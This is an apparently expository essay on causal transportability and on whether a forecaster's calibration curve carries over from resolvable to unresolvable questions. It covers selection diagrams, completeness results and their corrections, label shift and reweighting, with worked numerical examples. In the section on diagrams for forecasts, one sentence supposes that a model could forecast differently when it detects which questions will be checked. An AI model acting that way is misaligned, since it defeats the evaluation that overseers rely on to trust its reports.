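To prove that an effect is not transportable, a researcher has to produce two models that fit the diagram and agree on P, I and P*, but disagree on the effect in the target. Any method of calculation would receive the same data from both models and return the same number, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Failing to find a derivation is not enough, because one may still exist.

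Bareinboim and Pearl do this for the smallest diagram where transport fails. X affects Y, a hidden factor U affects both, and S points at Y. All variables are 0 or 1, U is a fair coin, and x = u in both models. They differ only in the equation for Y:

```
model 1:   y = x ⊕ u ⊕ s
model 2:   y = s ∨ (x ⊕ u)
```

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and ∨ gives 1 if at least one is. A story makes the equations easier to follow. Half the people in each population are takers, who will take a drug if left to themselves, and half are avoiders, who won't. Y is recovery, and S is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. The equations then say who recovers:

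| Person and treatment | Source, both models | Target, model 1 | Target, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taker with the drug | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taker without the drug | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoider with the drug | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoider without the drug | No | Yes | Yes |

In the source, people who choose for themselves never recover. In a trial there, half of each group recovers, because random assignment gives half the people the opposite of what they would have chosen. In the target, where there is no trial, everyone gets what they choose and recovers. This is true in both models, but if a health ministry gave the drug to everyone in the target, 50% would recover in model 1 and 100% in model 2.

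The all-or-nothing rates are not essential. If chance reverses one outcome in ten, 10% of people who choose for themselves recover in the source and 90% in the target, while the trial still shows 50% recovery. The two predictions for the target are then 50% and 90%.

The hidden factor and the S arrow are both needed to prevent the transfer, since the target's own observations would give the answer if there were no hidden factor, and the trial would give it if there were no S arrow. Bareinboim and Pearl show that an effect may also fail to transport when S points at one of the outcome's causes instead of the outcome itself, if hidden factors link that cause to the treatment.

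Such a proof assumes nothing about the form of the equations. A researcher who knows more, for example that a drug never harms anyone, may be able to rule out one of the two models. Even without such knowledge, the data may narrow the answer to a range.

### What the algorithms return

Pearl and Bareinboim's 2014 paper gives a simple recursive test that looks for an S-admissible set, then checks whether that set's distribution under treatment is also transportable. The test confirms many transportable effects, and Bareinboim and Pearl's sID algorithm also finds the ones it misses. sID breaks the effect into factors, one for each group of variables linked by hidden common causes. It tries to transport each factor directly and, if that fails, to compute it from the target's observations. It returns a formula for the effect or, if it fails, the part of the diagram responsible.

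Such an algorithm is sound if every formula it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a formula whenever one exists. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that sID is both, so if it fails, no formula exists. They also prove that the do-calculus is complete for this task, which means that its three rules and ordinary probability are enough to derive every valid formula.

Researchers rarely have a single source in which they can run any experiment they like. *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments* (Bareinboim, Lee and colleagues, 2013) covers several sources, each with its own limited set of experiments. *General Transportability* (Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) allows any mixture of observations and experiments from any number of populations, and also covers effects within subgroups. Its algorithm's running time grows at most with the fourth power of the number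 of variables, multiplied by the number of available experiments. That growth is manageable for a computer, but drawing a defensible diagram with many variables is much harder.

Several sources together can answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, describe a target hospital planning a new protocol with two treatments in sequence, where the second depends on whether the patient develops a certain complication. Two other hospitals have run controlled studies under their own protocols. At the first hospital, the complication follows the first treatment as often as it would at the target hospital, but survival differs. At the second, survival under each combination of treatments is the same as at the target hospital, but the complication occurs at a different rate.

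Suppose that under the new protocol everyone gets the first treatment, and only patients with the complication get the second. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 30% of treated patients in the first hospital develop the complication, and that survival in the second hospital is 90% with the first treatment alone and 80% with both. Survival under the new protocol should then be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%. This calculation relies on the diagram's assumption that the complication affects survival only through the treatment it triggers. Correa and Bareinboim give a complete algorithm for policies like this one, in which treatment depends on the patient's condition.

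### Later corrections to the completeness results

Some of these theorems have needed correction. The sID algorithm builds on ID, an algorithm for single populations that is sound and complete. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) shows that a well-known corollary about ID is false. According to the corollary, an effect is identifiable only if no subset of its treatments and outcomes has a hedge, a structure that obstructs identification. In Shpitser's counterexample, the effect of setting two variables together is identifiable even though the effect of setting one of them alone is not. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) state a corollary of the same form for transport, which fails for the same reason, since transport reduces to identification when S points at every variable. Researchers can therefore determine whether an effect transports by running the algorithm on that effect,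 but not by looking for hedges among subsets of its treatments and outcomes.

A second problem concerns positivity, the assumption that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) shows that without this assumption, the do-calculus can give wrong answers when researchers combine several experiments in one population. Assuming positivity, however, invalidates an earlier completeness proof by Lee, Correa and Bareinboim. The paper supplies a new algorithm and proves it sound and complete, and *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) extends the result to effects within subgroups. Both papers' results concern a single population. The completeness proof in *General Transportability* relies on the earlier theorem, so it needs a similar repair before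 the failure of its algorithm can be treated as proof that a finding doesn't transport. This doesn't affect the derivations above, which use the rules directly and are valid wherever positivity holds.

Completeness also holds only for a given class of questions. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) confirms that the do-calculus is complete for the standard single-population problems but finds it incomplete for a broader problem. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, relax the usual assumption that data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their framework reproduces the standard transport results and also handles time series, but some claims about its completeness remain conjectures.

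### Complete relative to a diagram

An even more important limit is that all of these algorithms take the diagram as given, and their soundness and completeness give no reason to believe it. Soundness means that the formula is right if the diagram is right. Completeness means that the algorithm reports failure only if no formula would work under the same assumptions.

In the cholesterol example, the formula predicted heart disease in 6.5% of people under the drug. Suppose the population's diet has changed, raising the risk for drug takers with low cholesterol from 5% to 12%, so that S should also have pointed at heart disease. The true figure is then 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 20% = 12.8%. A complete algorithm would have reported failure on the correct diagram, which contains the structure from the two-model proof, but on the wrong diagram it returns the formula and its answer of 6.5%. The doctors'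 data on drug use and cholesterol look the same either way, so the doctors would find the mistake only by recording heart disease.

A reported failure is relative to the diagram too, since an unnecessary S arrow can rule out a formula that would have worked.

### Predictions instead of effects

The formulas so far concern the effects of interventions. A forecaster often wants only P*(y | x), the probability of Y among cases where X happens to take a certain value. Transporting this kind of quantity is called statistical transportability. Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, require no experiments and start from full observations P in the source and observations P*(w) of only some variables W in the target. A statistical relation transports if these data and the causal graphs of the two populations determine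 its value in the target.

They imagine an internet company that records which type of advertisement each customer sees (X), whether the customer buys the product (Y), and the customer's age (W). Age affects both the choice of advertisement and the decision to buy. The company is expanding to another country and wants to predict purchases from the advertisement shown. If the countries differ only in their age distribution, the formula is:

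P*(y | x) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) P(x | w) P*(w) / Σ_w P(x | w) P*(w)

The extra factor P(x | w) is needed because seeing a particular advertisement is evidence about a customer's age. Suppose half the customers at home are young, and the company shows a video to 80% of the young and 20% of the old. Among viewers, 10% of the young and 30% of the old buy. Since 80% of viewers are young, 14% of all viewers buy. In the new country, only 20% of customers are young. If the company shows the video at the same rates there, half the viewers are young and 20% of all viewers buy.

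Predictions and effects can respond very differently to the same change. The third column below covers a company that stays at home but now shows the video to 40% of the young and 60% of the old:

| | At home | New country | At home, new rule for the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers among those who saw the video | 14% | 20% | 22% |
| Buyers if everyone saw the video | 20% | 26% | 20% |

The new rule leaves the effect of the video unchanged, because an S arrow into the treatment doesn't matter for causal effects. But it raises the share of buyers among those who saw the video from 14% to 22%, since more of these viewers are now old. To update this prediction, the company needs to know its new rule, P*(x | w).

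A prediction P(y | x) involves no intervention, so we keep all the arrows in the diagram, and the prediction transports directly if X d-separates Y from S. Under the new rule, the diagram contains the path S → X ← W → Y. X is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it makes S and Y dependent. For a causal effect, we would delete the arrows into X, which would remove the path.

If buying behavior differs in the new country, for instance because people there are less wealthy, S points at Y. The company then has to learn P*(y | x, w) from purchases in that country, not from its records at home. Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm decides whether a finding transports for any diagram and any choice of measured variables, and they prove that it is complete. Unlike the basic definition of a selection diagram, their version also lets a variable have different causes in the two populations.

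Whether the two populations share a mechanism also determines how much data a prediction needs. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) considers a forecaster who predicts Y from its direct causes, using a large source sample of N cases and a small target sample of n. If the mechanism for Y is the same in both populations, the bound on the forecaster's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so a large source sample can make up for a small target sample. If the mechanism may differ, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and it offers no guarantee without outcomes from the target.

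## When does a calibration curve transport from one population to another?

A calibration curve involves no intervention, so transferring it to new questions is a problem of statistical transportability, like predicting purchases from the advertisement a customer saw. The quantity to transport is P*(Y=1 | F=p), the calibration curve in the target population. Pearl and Bareinboim say that one reason to transfer statistical findings is to avoid measuring some variables again in the target. For unresolvable questions, that variable is the true answer, Y, which nobody can measure in the target.

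Even without outcomes, the user can collect data from the target population by running the forecaster on unresolvable questions, recording its probabilities, and sorting the questions by topic or any other visible feature.

### The transport formula for calibration

The curve transports directly if Y is independent of S given F:

P*(Y=1 | F=p) = P(Y=1 | F=p)

Someone who knows the forecast then learns nothing more about the answer from knowing which population the question came from. This condition is demanding because the forecast has to account for every difference between the populations that is relevant to the answer. Let K be the features of a question, such as its type, and suppose the populations differ only in their mix of types. If the type affects the answer, the path S → K → Y is open, and holding F fixed doesn't block it.

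Holding K fixed does block it. F and K together are then S-admissible, meaning that the population adds no information about the answer once we know both. The formula follows in three steps:

```
P*(Y=1 | F=p)
(1)  = P(Y=1 | F=p, s*)
(2)  = Σ_k P(Y=1 | F=p, K=k, s*) P(K=k | F=p, s*)
(3)  = Σ_k P(Y=1 | F=p, K=k) P*(K=k | F=p)
```

The derivation follows the one for reweighting by age, and S-admissibility again justifies dropping s* from the first factor in line 3. That factor now comes from the track record. The second factor requires only a count of the questions of each type among the target questions that received the forecast p.

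The formula also requires overlap at each forecast. If some type b questions in the target receive 80%, the source must also contain type b questions that received 80%, not just ones that received other forecasts, such as 30%.

Suppose a forecaster has assigned 80% to 300 resolvable questions. Of these, 200 are of type a, about public events, and 100 are of type b, about private decisions that later came out. In type a, 180 statements were true, or 90%. In type b, 60 were true, or 60%. That makes 240 out of 300, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 80%. Among the unresolvable questions that receive 80%, a quarter are of type a and three quarters of type b. If F and K are S-admissible, the share of true statements there is

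0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 60% = 67.5%

Each type's weight has to be its share of the target questions forecast at 80%, not its share of all target questions. If the target has equal numbers of type a and type b questions, but the forecaster gives 80% to type b three times as often as to type a, using the overall mix would give the wrong answer, 75%.

Now suppose that private decisions which stay secret are more surprising than those which come out, so that only 40% of the type b statements at 80% are true in the target. S then points at Y as well as K, and the right answer is

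0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 40% = 52.5%

The user sees the same questions, types and forecasts in both cases, so no target data without outcomes can show whether the 80% forecasts should be 67.5% or 52.5%. Any single estimate will be off by at least 7.5 percentage points in one of the two cases.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves a general version of this. In its first example, all cases in the target look exactly alike, but a quarter of the statements are true in one version of the target and three quarters in another. A procedure that works from source data with answers and target data without them must return the same probability for both versions, so it is wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. A second proof in the paper shows that even knowing the target's overall share of true statements wouldn't be enough. A forecaster gives half the statements 25% and the other half 75%, and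 is perfectly calibrated on the source. In the target, the two groups' truth rates swap, so statements given 25% are true three times out of four. In both populations half of all statements are true, yet every forecast in the target is off by 50 points.

### How finely to sort the questions

A user who worries about hidden differences within type b can split it further, for instance by who made the decision and how long ago. If the true answer depends on these features and the populations differ in them, splitting makes S-admissibility more plausible. But it also makes overlap harder to achieve, because with enough features every question is unique and the track record contains no counterpart for any target question.

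*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* studies language models that grade answers in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarization. To correct a grader's calibration for a new domain, the researchers tried importance weighting, which gives more weight to source cases that resemble those in the target. They trained a classifier to tell source questions from target questions by their wording, and it typically separated them perfectly. Hardly any source question resembled a target question, so the remaining weights were nearly equal after the researchers capped the extreme ones. The mean Brier score was 0.362 with or without the weighting.

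In an artificial test where the domains overlapped and weighting had to help, the code lowered the score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as weighting with the true proportions did, so the code was not at fault. The researchers conclude only that the domains don't overlap when described by word frequencies. A more abstract feature, such as whether a question requires arithmetic, might work better. Anyone using such a feature would have to argue that questions that share it are equally likely to be true in both domains.

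### Predicting from causes and predicting from effects

Many predictions run from causes to effects, as when a doctor estimates someone's risk of a heart attack from age and cholesterol. Others run from effects to causes, such as inferring a disease from a test result it produces. The direction determines which quantities stay fixed when the population changes.

At a hypothetical hospital, half the patients have a certain marker and half have a certain disease. The disease is present in 80% of patients with the marker and 20% of patients without it. A model that assigns patients those two probabilities is perfectly calibrated there. At a second hospital, 32% of patients have the marker, and nobody yet knows who has the disease.

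If the marker is a cause, such as a gene variant, and the hospitals differ only in how common it is, the diagram is S → marker → disease. If the marker is an effect, such as a positive blood test, and the hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, the diagram is S → disease → marker. The two diagrams lead to different results at the second hospital:

| | First hospital | Second hospital, marker is a cause | Second hospital, marker is an effect |
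|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| Patients with the disease | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Diseased, among patients with the marker | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Diseased, among patients without it | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Marker present, among diseased patients (sensitivity) | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Marker absent, among healthy patients (specificity) | 80% | 89% | 80% |

If the marker causes the illness, the model stays calibrated at the second hospital, but its sensitivity and specificity change. If the illness causes the marker, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but only half the patients to whom the model gives an 80% chance of illness are ill. In both cases the doctors have the same data, which are full records from the first hospital and the frequency of the marker at the second, so they also need to know whether the marker is a cause or an effect of the illness.

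If they know that the marker is an effect of the disease, they can correct the model without any diagnoses. Since 80% of diseased and 20% of healthy patients have the marker, a hospital where a share q of patients is diseased will find it in 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) of its patients. Setting this equal to 32% gives q = 20%. Of every 1,000 patients, 160 then have both the marker and the disease, and another 160 have the marker but are healthy, so the corrected probability of disease for a patient with the marker is 50%.

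Machine learning researchers call this situation label shift: the outcome's frequency changes, but the distribution of features given the outcome doesn't. The opposite case, where only the features' frequencies change, is covariate shift. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, estimate calibration error under label shift without target outcomes, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses the step of estimating the outcome's new frequency. Such corrections depend heavily on the assumption that the distribution of features given the outcome stays the same. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a label-shift correction improved the graders' scores in artificial data with label shift. Between real domains, it was the only method that made the scores worse on average, and it did harm in 49% of cases.

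Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, sets out the contrast in general form. The theorem about calibration requires the model's probability to equal the true risk for every combination of features, and the target to contain no combinations that the source lacks. A calibration curve on the diagonal doesn't guarantee the first condition. The forecaster with 240 true statements out of 300 is perfectly calibrated at 80% but fails it, because it gives 80% both to a group of statements that are true 90% of the time and to a group that are true 60% of the time. Its calibration therefore changes with the mix of the two groups, even if the type of question is a cause of the answer.

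In a mixed case, a third variable causes both the feature and the outcome. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If smoking rates differ between the populations, calibration, sensitivity and specificity can all change.

To test the framework, van Amsterdam used a review of cardiovascular models containing 1,170 comparisons between a model's original performance and its performance on new patients. Prognostic models mostly predict from causes, so their discrimination should vary more between populations than that of diagnostic models. The variance was about eight times as large for prognostic models, but only 16 of the comparisons involved diagnostic models. The review also had no figures on calibration, so these data don't test the claim that prognostic models keep their calibration.

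If a model's calibration and discrimination both hold up at a new hospital, the new patients may simply resemble the old ones. Stable calibration with changed discrimination is better evidence that calibration transports, because calibration held even though the populations differed. EuroSCORE, a prognostic model for death after heart surgery, showed the opposite pattern, with discrimination staying steady while calibration became much worse. This suggests that S had an arrow into death itself, for example because surgery improved, and not just into the recorded risk factors.

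A general forecaster sometimes reasons from causes to effects and sometimes the reverse. It predicts next month's election from causes such as the state of the economy, but it has to judge whether a dead politician meant to keep a promise from effects such as letters and votes. Its calibration on judgments of the second kind depends on how common sincere promises are in the population of questions, and we can't learn that from its record on elections.

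### When several causes change at once

The contrast between causes and effects is clean only if a single thing differs between the populations. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, examine what happens otherwise, using a simplified model of Alzheimer's disease and the gene variant APOE ε4. In their model, a person gets the disease if two things are true:

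- the person has either the gene variant or some alternative cause;
- the person also has a further cause that every case requires.

In the source population, 25% of people carry the variant, 15% have an alternative cause and 30% have the required cause. In the target, the figures are 30%, 20% and 40%. The three are independent, so a carrier's risk equals the frequency of the required cause, 30% in the source and 40% in the target. Across the whole population, 10.9% of people get the disease in the source and 17.6% in the target.

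Suppose researchers know the target's overall rate of 17.6% but not the frequencies of the causes. Their estimate of a carrier's risk depends on what they hold fixed:

| What stays the same | Carrier's risk in the target |
|---|---|
| Predictive values (the risk for carriers and for non-carriers) | 30.0% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 42.9% |
| Neither, but the odds of all three causes rise by the same factor | 38.2% |
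| True value | 40.0% |

Transport by predictive values does not use the 17.6%, and in effect assumes that the disease is more common in the target only because more people carry the variant. Transport by sensitivity and specificity combines them with the new rate using Bayes' rule. This is standard for diagnostic tests, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the usual way of adjusting a risk equation for prevalence. For a prognostic marker, however, they could find no simple causal explanation for both sensitivity and specificity staying fixed.

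They propose the last method for cases where researchers know nothing about which causes changed. It suits their example because the odds of the three causes rise by similar factors, between about 1.3 and 1.6. In simulations with 10,000 random pairs of populations per scenario, no method was best in every scenario. Transport by predictive values was exact when only the marker's frequency varied. When all the causes tended to rise and fall together, the new method did best, followed by transport by sensitivity and specificity, then transport by predictive values.

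In a selection diagram with only the variant and the disease, S points at the disease because its other causes differ in frequency between the populations, and no transport formula exists. Researchers can make progress only because they know how many people in the target population fall ill and make assumptions beyond those in the diagram. For unresolvable questions, nobody has a record of what share of the statements is true. If the researchers knew only that 30% of the target population carries the variant, transport by predictive values would still give 30%, but the label-shift calculation would now give about 48%. The truth lies between the two, and the researchers would have no data for choosing between them.

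### Estimating performance without target outcomes

Statisticians have methods for estimating a model's errors in a population where they can observe features but not outcomes. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, give the example of a health system that has administrative records on its patients but would need specialized assessments to find out who has the disease. They assume S-admissibility and overlap for the features the model uses.

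Under these conditions, researchers can measure the average error for each type of case in the source, then average those errors, weighting each type by its share of the target. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and answer, so for the forecasts of 80%, a true statement adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a false one adds 0.8² = 0.64. The average is 0.10 for type a, where 90% of statements are true, and 0.28 for type b, where 60% are. The score is 0.16 in the source, where two thirds of cases are type a, and 0.235 in the target, where a quarter are.

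Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature like the question's type a prediction error modifier, because the size of the error depends on it. If the modifier's distribution differs between the populations, the model's measured performance can differ too. The method works even if the model is wrong, because even a badly miscalibrated forecaster has a well-defined error on each type of question, and researchers can reweight those errors.

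With many features, researchers can't tabulate every kind of case, so they estimate the probability that a case with given features comes from the target and weight each source case by the corresponding odds. In a simulation, Steingrimsson and colleagues fitted a correct model whose mean squared error was 22.5 in the source and 45.8 in the target. The weighted estimate of the target error, which used no target outcomes, was also 45.8. For a model of the wrong form, the source error was 34.5, while the true target error and the weighted estimate were both 66.3. The simulated data met both conditions by design, so these results show how well the method can work but not how often real populations meet those conditions.

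S-admissibility may require many features that the model doesn't use. For example, a forecaster might ignore who wrote a question. If the author's identity helps predict the answer and the populations have different authors, the user still has to include that identity in K.

Later work makes the same assumptions but has looser data requirements. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) developed further estimators for the same setting. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) applies the approach to students whose outcomes are partly unobserved, and notes that S-admissibility here amounts to assuming that outcomes are missing at random given the features. For a forecaster, this would mean that among questions with the same features, whether the answer is ever revealed doesn't depend on what the answer is. That assumption is false in the example where secret decisions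 are more surprising than disclosed ones.

*Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) covers cases where privacy rules allow only summaries of the target population to be released, such as the average age of patients. One of its methods weights the source cases so that their averages match the published ones. It gives the right answer in large samples if either the outcome or the logarithm of the correct weights is a linear function of the summarized features. A user could weight questions the same way, knowing only what share of the target questions concerns each topic.

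Machine learning results show the risk of relying on the source alone. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit-image classifier had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 1.5 percentage points on its source collections and 16.2 on a new one. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), methods that use source outcomes to calibrate a model for a new domain tend to be too optimistic, because the model usually remains less accurate there even after it is adapted, and the source outcomes don't reflect this.

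The most extreme case comes from *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which trains a small classifier to predict from a video model's internal state whether the model has seen enough evidence to answer a question. The classifier's calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 14% with the old cutoff and 87% with a cutoff chosen using the benchmark's answers. So the classifier's scores still separated the cases well, but they were on the wrong scale.

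The paper also explains why two standard repairs fail without answers from the target population. A label-shift estimate starts from the share of cases above the old cutoff, but that cutoff is wrong for the target population. Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds of every case by the same factor, which moves the probabilities towards or away from 50% but can't change which cases fall on which side of a fixed cutoff.

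### Predictors built to transport

Instead of correcting a predictor for each new population, its designers can try to make it immune to the expected changes. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, do this with selection diagrams. Their example is a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. Cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Hospitals have different prescription habits, so S points at aspirin, and the data don't include smoking:

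```
cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← S
cancer → chest pain ← aspirin
```

In a hypothetical example, half the patients at each of two hospitals smoke, and lung cancer affects 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, or 10% of patients overall. The training hospital prescribes aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, so 16.4% of its aspirin takers have cancer. The other hospital prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking, so only 10% of its aspirin takers have cancer. A tool that learned to treat aspirin as a sign of cancer at the training hospital will overstate the risk for aspirin takers at the other one.

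One remedy is to use only features that leave cancer independent of S, but this diagram has no useful features that qualify. Aspirin is a collider between smoking and S, and chest pain is a descendant of aspirin, so using either one opens a path from S to cancer. Without them, the tool would have to predict 10% for everyone.

Subbaswamy and colleagues propose to predict from P(cancer | chest pain, do(aspirin)), where the do-operator removes the arrows into aspirin, including the one from S. This probability is proportional to P(cancer) × P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin). It accounts for aspirin masking pain but doesn't use the prescription as evidence about smoking. They call this approach graph surgery and prove that it finds stable predictors in strictly more situations than feature selection does.

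A stable predictor need not be calibrated, though. Suppose that among aspirin takers, 40% of cancer patients and 10% of others have chest pain. Graph surgery gives an aspirin taker with chest pain a 31% probability of cancer at every hospital. This is correct where doctors prescribe without regard to smoking, but at the training hospital 44% of such patients have cancer, since most of them smoke. The method protects against large errors when prescribing habits change, but it discards information that would have made predictions more accurate at the training hospital.

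Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) train a model to be calibrated in each of several domains separately, and prove in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that under certain conditions such a model is free of spurious correlations. In the marker example, if the marker is an effect of the disease and the hospitals have different disease rates, a model that gives 80% to every patient with the marker can't be calibrated at both, so requiring calibration at both rules it out. But the model would meet that requirement at two hospitals with equal disease rates, so the guarantee depends on having training domains that differ in the ways the target will.

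*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests a simpler version, in which researchers fit one temperature to all domains except the target. This lowered the graders' Brier score by 0.163 on average but made it worse in 17% of cases. A temperature fitted to a single other domain lowered the score by 0.147 on average and made it worse in 13% of cases. Using sixteen answers from the target lowered it by 0.171 and made it worse in 9% of cases. The paper concludes that reliable transfer "requires target evidence or a defended transport assumption", but researchers can't get even sixteen answers for unresolvable questions.

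A predictor built from a single source population is multicalibrated if it is calibrated on each of a large collection of overlapping groups as well as overall. Such a predictor is universally adaptable, which means that its average prediction is close to the true average outcome in any target population that differs from the source only in the mix of those groups. Its designers don't need to know the target in advance, whereas reweighting must be redone for each target. *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (2024) extends the idea to medical studies that end before every patient's outcome is known.

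For the forecaster with the 300 questions, multicalibration would mean replacing the 80% with 90% on type a and 60% on type b. Both forecasts would stay calibrated under any mix of the two types, including the one that lowered the old curve to 67.5%. But if only 40% of the type b statements are true in the target, the new forecast of 60% is still 20 points too high. The forecaster could not have learned this from any group of questions in the source.

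## What would a selection diagram for resolvable and unresolvable questions look like?

Nobody appears to have published a selection diagram for resolvable and unresolvable questions, so the diagrams below are based on the general theory. The closest published work is *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), which draws selection diagrams for models that read medical images. The problem is similar because a hospital that uses such a model in daily practice usually has no confirmed diagnosis to compare with its output.

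A diagram for forecasts needs five variables:

- K, the features of the question, such as its topic and how long ago the events took place;
- Y, the true answer;
- E, the evidence that the model sees;
- F, the forecast;
- R, whether anyone records the answer, with R=1 for resolvable questions and R=0 for unresolvable ones.

The features of a question (K) can affect its answer (Y), the available evidence (E) and the forecast (F), so K has arrows to all three. The model forms its forecast from the evidence, so E has an arrow to F. The arrow between the answer and the evidence is harder to draw.

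### Which way the arrow between truth and evidence runs

When a question is about a hidden fact, the truth comes first and leaves traces. Suppose a fraud is discovered in a ministry, and the question is whether the minister knew about it beforehand. If she did, there will probably be memos and witnesses, so the arrow is Y → E.

With future events, the evidence E comes before the outcome Y. A company's announcement that it will close a factory helps bring about the closure, so E → Y. Often the evidence and the outcome don't affect each other but have a common cause. Opinion polls and election results, for example, both depend on what voters think, so E ← voters' opinions → Y.

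Castro and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart in medicine by imagining that someone edits the image. Editing a photograph of a mole can't change the laboratory result from a biopsy, so the disease is the cause and the image the effect. But it could change the verdict of a doctor who only looks at the photograph, so that verdict is an effect of the image. The same test works for forecasts. Forging a memo doesn't change what the minister knew, whereas stopping the company's announcement might keep the factory open. The test can be hard to apply. A radiologist's report seems to follow from the scan, but the radiologist may also have seen the patient's blood tests.

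The direction of this arrow limits which track records a user can draw on. Forecasting benchmarks consist largely of future events, while many unresolvable questions concern hidden facts. A single graph for both would need arrows in both directions between Y and E, which is the kind of loop that selection diagrams don't allow. The user can avoid the loop by using only hidden facts that later came out as the source, for example what ministers turned out to have known once the archives opened. That record will be much shorter than the full one. The graph for hidden facts is:

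```
K → Y → E → F
K → E
K → F
```

None of the diagrams below has an S arrow into F. This assumes that the model gives the same forecast for the same question and evidence in both populations, which could be false if it can detect which questions someone will check.

### Three places where S can point

If the populations differ only in their mix of questions, S points at K. For example, the unresolvable questions might be about intelligence services more often and transport ministries less often. Holding K fixed blocks every path from S to Y, so F and K together are S-admissible and the reweighting formula for calibration applies.

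S points at Y if the share of true statements differs between the populations even among questions with the same features. For example, governments may be more likely to keep their archives closed if their ministers knew about a fraud. No set of variables can separate S from Y when an arrow joins them directly, so neither direct transport nor reweighting is valid. For future events, where the evidence is a cause of the answer, this arrow means that the same evidence may lead to different outcomes in the two populations, and only outcomes from the target could show how they differ. For hidden facts, the label-shift correction can still work, but only if the truth produces evidence in the same way in both populations.

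That condition fails if S points at E. In the cases that came out, the ministry might have kept a dated log of who received which memo, while in the cases that never will, there are only the recollections of colleagues. The diagram then contains the path

S → E ← Y

E is a collider on this path. Before anyone looks at the evidence, Y is independent of S given K, so the share of true statements is the same in both populations. Holding E fixed makes them dependent, and so does holding F fixed, because F is a descendant of E. An accusation from a colleague is weaker evidence than an entry in a log, even if ministers in the two populations were equally likely to know. Castro and colleagues describe a close parallel in medicine, where a disease has different physical signs in different populations. They conclude that nobody can correct for this without strong assumptions about the form of the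 difference.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice between Y and E. Take a single type of question, with half the statements in the source true. The evidence there points to guilt for 90% of the ministers who knew and for 10% of those who didn't. The model gives 90% when the evidence points to guilt and 10% otherwise, so it is perfectly calibrated. In the target, it gives 90% to three quarters of the statements:

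| | Source | Target, if S points at Y | Target, if S points at E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements forecast at 90% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| True, among all statements | 50% | 81% | 50% |
| True, among those forecast at 90% | 90% | 97.5% | 60% |
| True, among those forecast at 10% | 10% | 32.5% | 20% |

If S points at Y, the evidence is as reliable as before, and about 81% of the ministers must have known for the model to forecast 90% so often. If S points at E, half of them knew, as in the source, and the evidence has become less reliable. The last column assumes that colleagues accuse 90% of the ministers who knew and 60% of those who didn't. Other rates would also fit, but only half of all statements are true, so at most 50 of every 75 statements forecast at 90% can be true, or 67%.

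The user sees the same forecasts in both cases. They can rule out S pointing at K alone, because if it did, the forecasts for a given type of question would have the same distribution as in the source. But they can't tell whether the 90% forecasts are too low or far too high. A user who wrongly places S at Y and applies the label-shift correction will raise the 90% to 97.5%, when the right figure is 60%. If S points at both Y and E, the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

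### Resolution as an effect

A selection diagram treats the difference between the populations as imposed from outside. Alternatively, we can model a single population of questions, only some of which have recorded answers. R is then an effect of other variables, with arrows pointing into it, and the track record is the sample with R=1.

Pearl and Bareinboim leave this second problem, sampling selection bias, out of their selection diagrams, which cover only "nature-induced, not man-made disparities". The notation often causes confusion. *Generalizability in Causal Inference* (Cinelli and Bareinboim, 2019) uses a node called S both for the difference between populations and for entry into the sample. Here R always stands for entry into the track record.

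Unresolvable questions belong partly to each problem. Some can't be resolved whatever researchers choose to do, because nobody can observe a history in which, say, a failed bank survived. Others stay unresolved because people decide to close archives, or because benchmark designers decide to drop questions that would be hard to settle.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, give the exact condition for learning a conditional probability from a selected sample. Applied to forecasts, it says that the track record alone determines the calibration curve for all questions if and only if

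Y ⊥ R | F

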